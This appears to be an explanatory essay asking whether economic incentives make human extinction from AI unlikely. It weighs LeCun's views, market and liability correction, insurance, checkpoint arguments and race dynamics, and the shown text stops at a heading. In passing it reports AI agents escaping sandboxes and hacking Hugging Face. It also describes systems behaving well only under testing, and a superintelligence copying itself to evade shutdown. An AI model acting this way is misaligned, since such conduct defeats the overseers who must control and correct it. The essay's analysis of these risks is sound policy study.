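# Do economic incentives make human extinction from AI unlikely?

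## The argument that nobody profits from human extinction

The incentive argument is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) is unlikely to cause human extinction because no developer, customer or investor gains from it. An AI company depends on subscriptions and on investors who expect a return, and a product that killed everyone would eliminate both and kill the company's founders and their families. Many firms sell harmful products, but a tobacco company can stay in business by replacing the smokers it loses, while an AI company could not survive human extinction.

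Concern that AI could cause human extinction reached mainstream politics in September 2026. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen (2026) recounts both statements in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* and then disagrees with them. Many people find it absurd that a business would knowingly build something that would destroy it, and the incentive argument starts from that intuition.

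### Terms

Extinction is the death of every human being, so a plague that killed nine people in ten would be a catastrophe but not extinction. Disempowerment leaves people alive but, much like animals in a well-run zoo, permanently unable to control what happens to them.

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including military planning. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers intended. For example, a customer-service program might learn to close complaints without resolving them. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because doing so helps with a final goal. Someone whose final goal is to cure the sick may study chemistry for years only because it helps them do that.

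### Five premises

"Nobody profits from it, so it will not happen" is a poor inference as it stands. Nobody profits from a plane crash either. To reach its conclusion the incentive argument requires more, and five premises cover the versions in circulation:

1. No developer gains from extinction.
2. Danger would show itself in time, and markets and law would correct it.
3. A developer who foresees a grave risk will hold back.
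4. AI systems will do what their developers want.
5. Even an AI with goals of its own would gain from keeping people alive.

The dead-customers version combines premises 1, 3 and 4. If premise 4 is false, the developer's wish to stay in business no longer determines what the system does. If premise 3 is false, a developer may build a system it fears.

A market-correction version, closer to how people think about aircraft or medicines, depends on premise 2. It still works if a company is reckless and some systems misbehave, provided that the early accidents are small enough to learn from. Premise 1 matters here only because it gives everyone a motive to act on the lesson. The trade version relies on premise 5 alone. In this version, the AI has goals of its own, and a living human population is worth more to it than a dead one.

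The argument is hardest to dismiss when an optimist combines all three versions as layers. If, for illustration, each version had a one-in-ten chance of failing and the failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a thousand cases. But the failures are probably not independent. A misaligned system that concealed its aims would break premise 4, and it would also break premise 2, because the danger would not show. And the developer could not hold back from a risk it was unable to see.

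### LeCun on companies, law and brakes

Yann LeCun is the best-known defender of this outlook. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. He led AI research at Facebook, later Meta, and now heads the start-up AMI Labs. He relies more on premises 2, 3 and 4 than on premise 1.

When Yann LeCun ran the Facebook laboratory, an interviewer asked him about a hedge fund bot that is programmed to maximise returns and discovers that the best trade is to buy a great deal of food and then destroy the rest of the world's supply. In Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun*, he answered that most companies work for neither good nor evil, "they're just maximizing profits", and that rules and laws keep the economy from going haywire. He said the same would be true of AI, and that learning to build reliable systems would take time,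 as it did with aircraft. On this account, companies behave tolerably because the law makes harm expensive, and the profit motive alone guarantees nothing. But his answer doesn't address timing, since a court could fine the fund only after the food had been destroyed.

LeCun also doubts that engineers would make the necessary mistakes. In a 2016 Facebook post, reproduced in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016), he compared a machine that takes over the world to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to switch it off, and said that only a series of stupid decisions could produce such a machine. In a public Facebook debate in 2019 with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, he argued that an existential threat would have to be designed deliberately, and that engineers can rewrite a machine's objective far more easily than lawmakers can reshape people.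 As evidence, he said that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier and had since changed its criteria again. Russell drew the opposite lesson, because companies had built click-maximisers in the first place and the results had come about without anyone needing to intend them.

Bengio, who took part, suggested that LeCun and Russell might differ mainly in how much risk they would tolerate. LeCun seemed content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but Russell did not, given the stakes.

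The exchange most often associated with LeCun's view was with Eliezer Yudkowsky, on Twitter in April 2023. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about extinction from AI for about two decades. LeCun argued that societies already know how to control entities more capable than any individual, because they control corporations through corporate law. He had made much the same argument to Russell, but conceded that the method occasionally fails on corporations and governments, and he considered that failure a more immediate existential threat than AI.

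Yudkowsky rejected the comparison. He replied that groups of people scale very poorly, and that he was not sure all of Meta's employees together were more brilliant than the mathematician John von Neumann in every dimension. A corporation can do ten thousand things at once, but its cleverest scheme is still one that a person could think of, and a regulator can hire people about as clever. The history of the East India Company offers some support for both sides. The company raised armies and ruled much of India, and the British state eventually took that power away, which supports LeCun. But this took about a century, and after human extinction nobody would be left to do the same to an AI.

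Around the same time, LeCun argued that, at worst, developers would fail to make such systems safe and nobody would deploy them. He repeated this at a press event in Paris that June. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him as saying, "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." He said nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had invented one, yet turbojets later became extremely reliable. This argument combines premise 3 with premise 2, since the developer has to realise the danger before it is too late to stop. The turbojet comparison is weaker than it seems, because an early jet engine failure killed at most the people on board and some on the ground, and engineers could then fix the design.

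By late 2026 LeCun had not changed his mind. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain, but says "we will still be their boss". In October, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. This followed a series of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their restraints. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without human direction. LeCun called the incidents entirely preventable. He said the agents had done exactly what people asked, and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed.

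Later that month in Seoul, Yann LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction. He said that developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place, and that an all-powerful AI could not appear overnight because progress comes gradually across many fields. 박 (2026) reported his remarks in Korean in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

His diagnosis of the Hugging Face incident is hard to reconcile with his older claim about engineers. In 2019 he thought that only "ridiculously stupid" people would leave out the safeguards, but in 2026 he describes some of the world's leading AI companies as having botched them. Calling the incident "preventable" means that a competent developer could have prevented it, whereas premise 3 is about what actual developers will do. The incident does give premise 2 some support, because the breach came to light and the US Treasury Secretary,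 Scott Bessent, publicly held OpenAI's management responsible for it.

### Economists and executives

The economist Joshua Gans gives a short version of the trade argument in *I think we will be ok*. He is responding to a calculation of what society should pay for safety, which Chad Jones of Stanford presented at a conference Gans attended. By Gans's account, Jones's reasoning implies spending about 5% of GDP on existential risk from superintelligence if a life is worth around $10 million. People are not slowing AI down, Gans argues, because its economic value is too high. In the standard story, a superintelligence kills everyone because it believes that people threaten its existence. But on his argument, people have no reason to threaten something so valuable to them, so it has no reason to strike first. The danger could arise only after it stopped being economically valuable to people.

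Gans's deduction works against self-defence as a motive, but it does not apply to an AI that wants the land or energy that people use. His starting point also makes premise 3 of the incentive argument look weak. If AI is too valuable for anyone to slow down, even when economists calculate that the risk justifies enormous spending, then developers are not holding back.

Franzen, a technology journalist, reaches premise 5 without relying on economics. He expects any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity to be intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence, and he counts on friendlier AIs to help fight any that didn't. He is much more worried about people who would use AI to kill other people.

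Executives who dismiss extinction have tended to give reasons other than the loss of customers. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* collects several of their remarks. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and he later said that nothing under development for the following year came near that kind of risk. Chief executives also disagree about whether the danger is real. Taylor reports a poll of 119 of them at a Yale summit in June 2023, in which 34% said that AI could destroy humanity within ten years, another 8% said within five, and the remaining 58% said that it could never happen. A poll at an invitation-only summit is a poor measure of the risk itself, but it shows that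 business experience alone does not make the incentive argument obvious.

LeCun argues in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) that executives who warn about AI's dangers gain by making their own products sound powerful, and that the public should ignore them. Five months later he told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone was the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Both remarks could be true if the executives are bad at marketing, but the second makes salesmanship a less convincing explanation for their warnings. The AI researcher David Krueger rejected that explanation in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate, but he thinks they are scared of what they are a few years from building and want someone to step in and defuse the race between them.

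### Wanting, risking and causing by accident

Both sides largely grant premise 1. Muehlhauser, answering LeCun in 2016, wrote that he did not know of anyone whose concern was a malevolent AI, and people who fear extinction seldom accuse a company of seeking it. A few thinkers, however, would welcome AI successors to humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* describes intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and reward, has argued that succession to AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting. Neither proposes killing anyone, but premise 1 is still safest as a claim about nearly all developers, and that claim becomes less reassuring as more people become able to build a powerful system.

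Premise 1 gives the conclusion weaker support than it appears to, because people can cause outcomes they don't want. A driver who speeds to a meeting doesn't want a crash, but accepts a small chance of one in order to arrive on time. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* describes a person who values humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as a career, and whose project has a 1% chance of ending that future. To this person, a 1% risk is equivalent to losing less than a tenth of a career. Even someone who dreads extinction would therefore go ahead if giving up the project meant a larger loss than that.

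According to Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, Sam Altman of OpenAI once put the risk of extinction from AI at about 2%, and later changed this to "big enough to take seriously". A 2% chance that all eight billion people die amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Someone who believes that estimate may keep building AI without wanting anyone to die, because they think the benefits justify the risk or expect competitors to build it anyway.

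Extinction could also happen without anyone wanting it or knowingly risking it. For decades, manufacturers filled refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons without knowing that these gases would thin the ozone layer. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Russell describes how AI could cause unintended harm. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because doing so can achieve a little more of the objective. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be terrible for them. The hedge fund's bot is an example, because its objective includes money but not whether other people eat. The resulting hunger requires no malice, and the bot's owners may have learned of its plan only from the news.

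## How markets, law and early warnings could keep AI safe

Chemists warned in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy ozone. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the ozone layer is now recovering. People outside the industry noticed the harm in time to stop it. According to premise 2 of the incentive argument, they would do the same with dangerous AI. Customers would stop paying for it, victims would sue, insurers would refuse to cover it, and regulators would step in after the first accidents.

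### Safety as part of the product

A business that buys an AI system wants it to follow instructions. If a customer-service program closes complaints without resolving them, the business loses customers and cancels the contract. The developer then has to find out why the program did this and retrain it. Training a model to do what its user meant makes it safer and easier to sell, so a company can fund a good deal of alignment work out of self-interest.

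Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest statement of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but stayed under human control. They say alignment training played a large part in the commercial success of language models. They expect companies to keep people in charge of AI mainly for business reasons, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense."

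Much of their case depends on the time it takes to put an invention to use. A laboratory may improve a model suddenly, but companies have to build products from it, and their customers have to reorganise their work around those products. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to visibly affect productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took over two decades, because nobody could safely let an unproven car practise at full scale on public roads.

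Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. They argue that such a system would have to prove itself in smaller jobs long before anyone gave it real power. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

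The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that safety concerns will keep adoption slow in high-stakes work. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow that very rapid adoption could leave regulators too little time, and they say the speed of adoption is something to keep watching.

Even with slow adoption, customers can only reward safety they can see. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give the example of Epic, a software company that sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was drawing on diagnoses doctors had already made.

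Rare failures are even harder to see. Suppose a system fails dangerously once in a million tasks. A customer who runs 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of never seeing a failure, and would then be as satisfied as if the system were perfect. If all customers together run a billion tasks, about a thousand failures will occur, and somebody will probably report one. Reporting failures after they happen is good enough when the damage is limited, such as a ruined spreadsheet, but not when a single failure could kill everyone.

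A system that behaved well only because people were testing it would be an even harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help catch it. They may be right, but customers who cannot tell an honest system from a convincing imitation will not pay extra for the honest one, so developers would need another reason to solve the problem.

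### Whether careless firms go out of business

Self-driving cars are the best example of a market that rewards caution. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies. Waymo, which has a reputation for careful deployment, has the best safety results. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla has often been accused of using its customers as test drivers, and when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, it was too early to tell how this would affect the company. They believe safety caused much of the difference in the companies' success. But a good part of that effect came from regulation, since a regulator took away Cruise's licence.

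*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses examples from two older industries to argue that cutting corners often helps a company compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing managers played down flaws they knew about in the 737 MAX's flight control system, and those flaws caused two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Both companies paid massive settlements but are still giants in their industries.

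The two cases do show correction at work. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash, and Boeing had to fix it before it could fly passengers again. But the market did not replace Boeing with a more careful company. Airlines that own hundreds of Boeing aircraft cannot switch quickly, and Airbus cannot build enough planes for everyone. Cruise, by contrast, had few customers and a stronger rival. An AI company whose models ran inside thousands of other businesses would be in a position more like Boeing's. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a careless company's eventual bankruptcy might be little consolation if the company were big enough, because "it might take down civilization with it." Their remedy is to prevent any company from becoming that powerful.

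The Volkswagen case also shows that an unsafe product can pass inspection for years. The cars' software detected laboratory tests and fully controlled emissions only during them. Regulators found nothing wrong until researchers measured the exhaust on the road.

### What courts can make a company pay

A company that expects to pay for the injuries it causes has a reason to prevent them. It will spend $1 million on a precaution that saves it $2 million in damages. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants to build AI policy around tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation. Other scholars would use tort law mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. But Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the central problem of AI companies putting other people at risk.

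Weil does not think existing law is adequate. Someone suing an AI company would normally have to prove negligence, as he explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024). That means naming a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and courts do not treat declining to build the system as such a precaution. Weil would have courts or legislatures apply strict liability instead, so that the company pays even if it was careful. The law already treats people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger this way, as he notes in *Your AI Breaks It?*.

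Victims would also have to show which company's system hurt them. Weil expects this to be easier for AI than for greenhouse gases, because people could trace many harms to a single system and developer. But it may still be difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor note that researchers still dispute how much harm social media's recommendation algorithms have done, and they think this is one reason neither markets nor regulators have corrected the algorithms.

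The size of the harm is a more serious obstacle. If a company worth $1 trillion built a system that did $100 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most 1% of the loss, leaving the rest to its victims. It would probably pay less, since its own value would collapse after such a disaster. The $1 trillion figure is realistic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026.

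This changes what the company will spend on safety. Suppose the $100 trillion disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any year. The expected harm is then $100 billion a year, but the company's expected bill is only $1 billion. A precaution that cost $10 billion a year and halved the risk would prevent $50 billion of expected harm but save the company only $500 million, so a company that looked only at its legal exposure would turn it down. The company would also have no financial reason to prefer a $2 trillion disaster to a $100 trillion one, because either would take everything it had.

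After extinction there would be no court and nobody to sue. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. He proposes that courts collect the money in advance, by adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident of a kind related to a possible catastrophe. These damages would reflect the catastrophe that might have happened.

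In a simplified example, the company would have to bear an expected harm of $100 billion a year. If its systems caused ten related accidents a year that led to judgments against it, each judgment would have to include about $10 billion in punitive damages. If such an accident happened only once in ten years, the judgment would have to be $1 trillion, the company's entire worth. If accidents were rarer than that, even bankruptcy would be too small a penalty.

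In reply to a reader, Weil agreed that his scheme would work poorly if small accidents were rare or if AI company leaders expected them to be. He also worries that a company could learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk, so he would set higher punitive damages where the precautions against the small accident would also reduce the large risk. American courts, however, currently reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and have no precedent for basing them on harm that has not occurred. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route. He also thinks that if AI improved very suddenly, early lawsuits would not finish in time to change anyone's behaviour.

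### What insurers will cover

An insurer can make a company more careful before any accident happens by charging more for risky conduct or refusing to cover it. Weil would therefore require AI developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. He also made this proposal in the Berkman Klein Center's 2026 talk *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. A company could train or release a powerful system only if an insurer would sell it a policy it could afford, so someone outside the company with money at stake would have to agree that the risk was acceptable.

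In 2026 many insurers were trying to avoid covering harm from AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, has written three exclusions for harm from generative AI, and insurers have increasingly asked state regulators for permission to use them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. S&P Global reported similar requests from American International Group and Great American, but also found that a start-up, Testudo, was preparing to sell AI cover. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who spoke to Insurance Journal, expects some insurers to charge extra to cover AI instead of excluding it.

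Insurers set prices from past losses, and EconoFact notes that they lack reliable data on AI incidents. The data they have comes mostly from ordinary disputes. AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a study by the broker Gallagher cited by Insurance Journal, but most AI litigation has been about issues such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination. Those cases help insurers price copyright claims but give them almost no information about the chance of losing control of a model.

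The insurance that AI companies have been able to buy is small compared with the harms in question. OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025), though one person familiar with the matter put the figure significantly lower. Even the full amount would cover only three millionths of a $100 trillion loss. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reported. Insurance had not fully paid for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster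 could be too big*.

Compulsory insurance would help with harms up to the size of the policy, but nobody would be left to pay or receive a claim after extinction. Like the developer, an insurer cannot lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to charge more to cover a disaster that could kill everybody than one that would only bankrupt it.

Shareholders are in much the same position. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic told prospective investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who takes that seriously has good personal reasons to be alarmed, but not much reason to pay less for the shares, because cash or government bonds would be just as worthless if humanity went extinct. Share prices can fall on the prospect of a lawsuit or a ban, but they are a poor guide to the risk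 of extinction.

The gaps in insurance may still slow AI down by discouraging buyers. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) treats the lack of cover as an obstacle to adoption and proposes four policies to build a proper market. A hospital that cannot insure an AI tool may decide not to buy it, which is the kind of friction Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. But this friction affects the buyers of AI more than the laboratories developing the next model.

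### Regulators and the lessons of accidents

Regulators can go beyond compensation and change how a whole industry works. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. New rules followed, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far. Narayanan and Kapoor list older industries, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation, in which competition reduced safety until regulation made companies bear the cost. They see no reason why AI should be an exception.

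The process can be untidy and still work. Waymo recalled its cars after finding that some could slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. Officials in Austin reported more incidents after an earlier software update, so the first repair was evidently incomplete. In 2026 Waymo recalled another 3,871 vehicles after reports that some had driven into closed construction zones on freeways. Each failure was visible and limited to a few vehicles, and the company could try again.

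Slow adoption offers no such protection against people who want to do harm, because an attacker can skip the work of fitting AI into an organisation. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with this in a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Rather than restrict AI models, they would strengthen society's defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grid operators find weaknesses in their software. They admit that the US government's record on such measures has been underwhelming.

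An AI system that escaped its developer's control could also do harm without first being adopted. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, how slowly hospitals or banks were adopting AI made no difference. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe of this kind far more speculative than misuse. They expect the same defences to help against it, but those defences may not be ready.

### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

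*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) argues more broadly that any path to extinction by a rogue AI passes through visible stages, or "natural checkpoints", at each of which people can intervene. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would want to keep them alive. It could do without them only once machines ran everything from mines to chip factories, and robotics is developing far more slowly than software. To kill people on a large scale, the AI would need weapons, which governments can refuse to put under its control. It would also need more data centres, which people would have to build.

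In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restate the argument formally: a dangerous superintelligence could arise only after several checkpoints, and people can intervene at each one, so they can prevent the catastrophe. The five checkpoints they list are decisions about whether to build the superintelligence, give up control of the resources it needs, fully automate the economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and keep the ability to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer, "don't build one", applies to the first. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt appealed to the last in 2016, when he asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he had come to see AI as an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.

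Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would work once a superintelligence exists, because it could earn money on financial markets, persuade or impersonate people, break into military networks and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off. The copying is easy to accept, since software can be copied in seconds, but hacking can't produce a chip factory that runs without engineers. As long as AI needs chip factories staffed by people, killing everyone would also cut off its own supply of hardware. The checkpoint that Richards and colleagues describe is therefore real, but an AI could wait while companies automated the factories for ordinary commercial reasons. They would do this through thousands of separate purchases, and no buyer would have reason to treat their own as the point to stop.

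Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoint before a superintelligence is built is more promising. To use it, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and then agree not to. Recognising the danger is difficult because models have gained abilities their developers did not predict, and researchers still understand little of how the models work internally. Attempts to reach agreement have a poor record. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but no leading laboratory took part.

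Swoboda and colleagues' version of the formal argument also falls short of what the incentive argument needs. It concludes that people are *able* to prevent a catastrophe, which hardly anyone on either side denies, but Premise 2 requires that they actually would. That depends on somebody at the checkpoint having the information, authority and motive to refuse.

### How much warning there would be

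Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback, commented on LeCun's exchange with Yudkowsky in 2023. He thought corporate law was a side issue and that the two men really disagreed about how much warning people would get and how reliably a company such as Meta would stop if it could not make its systems safe. He considered the amount of warning the more important question for technical experts to debate. He also distinguished the claim that there is no threat from the claim that people will see the threat and stop. Anyone who makes the second claim, he said, should support measuring the danger and creating institutions that can slow development.

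Most of the mechanisms in premise 2 depend on AI systems causing many small accidents before a large one. After small accidents, customers can learn which products to avoid, courts can impose Weil's punitive damages, insurers can collect data and regulators can write rules. If the first serious failure causes extinction, these responses would come too late. The incidents of 2026 were detected, but they are weak evidence about a system capable enough to hide its failures, because undetected incidents aren't counted.

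A warning also has to arrive early enough to act on. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported that Anthropic told investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Anthropic also listed a serious safety incident involving any company's frontier AI among the risks to its own business, so each developer has some stake in its rivals' safety. But in the same filing, Anthropic warned that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes. That bears on the other half of Christiano's question, whether a company that saw the danger would stop. LeCun was confident that it would, but Christiano's rough sense was that few people outside the field shared that confidence.

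## Why a company that wants to survive might still take the risk

Premise 3 of the incentive argument is that a developer who foresees a grave risk will hold back. This is appealing because the people who run the company would die along with everyone else. But a developer would realistically be weighing a large profit against some chance of disaster, not against certain death, and most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people who had no say in the decision.

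### Costs that fall on other people

An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on people other than the one who makes it. A bakery that runs noisy machines at four in the morning gets its bread out early, but its neighbours lose sleep. Because the baker doesn't have to pay for their lost sleep, he makes more noise than he would if he did, even if he has nothing against them.

The economist James Miller wrote a free-market textbook and credits markets with making most people in rich countries richer than medieval kings. But in his essay *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, he says markets are probably leading humanity towards an uncontrollable superintelligence that kills everyone, because AI combines all the features that make an externality (a harm to people outside a transaction) hard to correct. His example of an easy case is a noisy bakery, where the neighbours can talk to the baker,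 who might offer them free bread. If the bakery's smoke drifts over a whole city, too many people are affected for them all to bargain with the baker, but the city government can measure the air and set limits. Pollution that spreads around the world requires governments to agree with each other. If the harm will take years to appear, politicians gain little by preventing it. With AI, people also disagree about whether there is any harm to prevent, while the profits are immediate and could run to trillions of dollars.

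A commenter on the essay brought up the Coase theorem, which holds that people can resolve an externality by bargaining if property rights are secure and transaction costs are low. In principle, AI companies could pay everyone else to accept the risk. The commenter thought weak property rights were the main obstacle, because an AI that overthrew governments could take everything.

Customers also put others at risk. On AI Impacts' page about incentives, Katja Grace (2022) imagines someone who can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. This person believes that the AI lawyer has bad motives and that humanity is gradually disempowering itself by handing resources to such systems. But hiring the AI would add almost nothing to that problem and would save the client $9,900. A million such clients would save $9.9 billion in total and might together do far more harm than that,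 but each client controls only one of the million decisions.

In Grace's other example, the person weighing a career against a 1% risk to humanity believes that AI models will become dangerous at some scale but doesn't know which. The largest model so far is ready to deploy, and whoever decides whether to deploy the next one will face the same choice. If 50 successive models each carried an independent 1% risk, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be about 40%, even though nobody would have accepted a risk above 1% in any single decision.

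Grace also expects many of the dangers to take decades to arrive, and points out that people care much less about strangers in the future than about themselves now. This helps explain why a coal company might use an AI that mines coal too aggressively, if the serious damage would come long after its managers had retired. It explains less well why someone would accept a danger they expected within ten years, when they and their children would probably still be alive.

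### How much risk one developer would accept

A developer could want to survive and still take the risk. Suppose it gains *G* if its system works and loses *L* if there is a disaster. If the chance of disaster is *p*, it expects to gain (1 − *p*) × *G* and lose *p* × *L*, so it expects a net gain as long as *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 90, the developer minds a disaster nine times as much as it values success, and it will accept any risk below 10%. Premise 3 is right that a developer that feared disaster more would be more careful. If *L* were 990, for example, it would accept only risks below 1%. But the threshold reaches zero only if the loss is infinite, and people who drive to work or climb mountains don't treat their own deaths as an infinite loss.

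The highest acceptable risk falls to about one in 72 billion if each of the world's eight billion people would also lose 90 and only the developer stood to gain. But that calculation leaves out the benefits of a useful system to its customers and perhaps to everyone. If everyone else gains 1 when the system works, the threshold is 1/91, or about 1.1%. At any risk between 1.1% and 10%, the developer would go ahead even though people as a whole could expect to lose. Lawsuits could not make the developer bear everyone's losses, because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

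### When a rival will go ahead anyway

Suppose a rival will build a similar system regardless, with a 10% chance of disaster, and the developer gains nothing if the rival succeeds. Staying out now gives the developer a 10% chance of losing 90, an expected loss of 9. If the developer joins in and the total risk becomes *p*, its expected payoff is 10 × (1 − *p*) − 90 × *p*, or 10 − 100*p*. This is better than losing 9 as long as *p* is below 19%. A developer that would accept a risk of only up to 10% without a rival will now join in even if doing so raises the total risk from 10% to almost 19%.

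If the two companies had to split the market, so that the developer gained only 5, it would stop at a total risk of about 14.7%. Competition that lowers profits therefore makes the developer somewhat less willing to take the risk. But the developer may believe that its own entry adds no risk, because the rival's system is equally dangerous either way. It will then proceed at any risk short of certainty, since its choice affects only its profit.

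Miller applies this reasoning to employees. A researcher who expects AI to kill everyone can still justify working on it, because if they quit, the company would replace them with someone almost as good. One reader objected that a chief executive is in a different position because they control the company's spending. This objection is a good one when the company is far ahead. If a leader with a two-year advantage stopped, the danger might arrive two years later, and people could use that time. But a company tied with four others might delay it by only a few weeks.

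Chad Jones, the Stanford economist whose talk Gans responded to, described the position of AI companies as "a classic prisoner's dilemma" in an interview with Gilson (2026). He imagines each company reasoning that it should join the race because slowing down wouldn't change what happens and it may be safer than the others. A careful company would make everyone safer if it displaced a careless one, but if all five companies in a race believe they are the safest, at least four of them are wrong.

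In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The invented numbers can produce one. Keep *G* at 10 and *L* at 90, and suppose that one developer working alone creates an 8% risk of disaster, while two working in a hurry create a 15% risk. The developer's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival proceeds |
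|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 0 | −7.2 |
| **Developer proceeds** | 2 | −5 |

If the rival holds back, the developer gets 2 by proceeding and nothing by holding back. If the rival proceeds, the developer loses 5 by proceeding and 7.2 by holding back. So it proceeds either way. The rival reasons the same way, so both proceed even though they know the danger and want to survive. Each expects to lose 5, when they would have lost nothing if both had held back.

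### A model of the race

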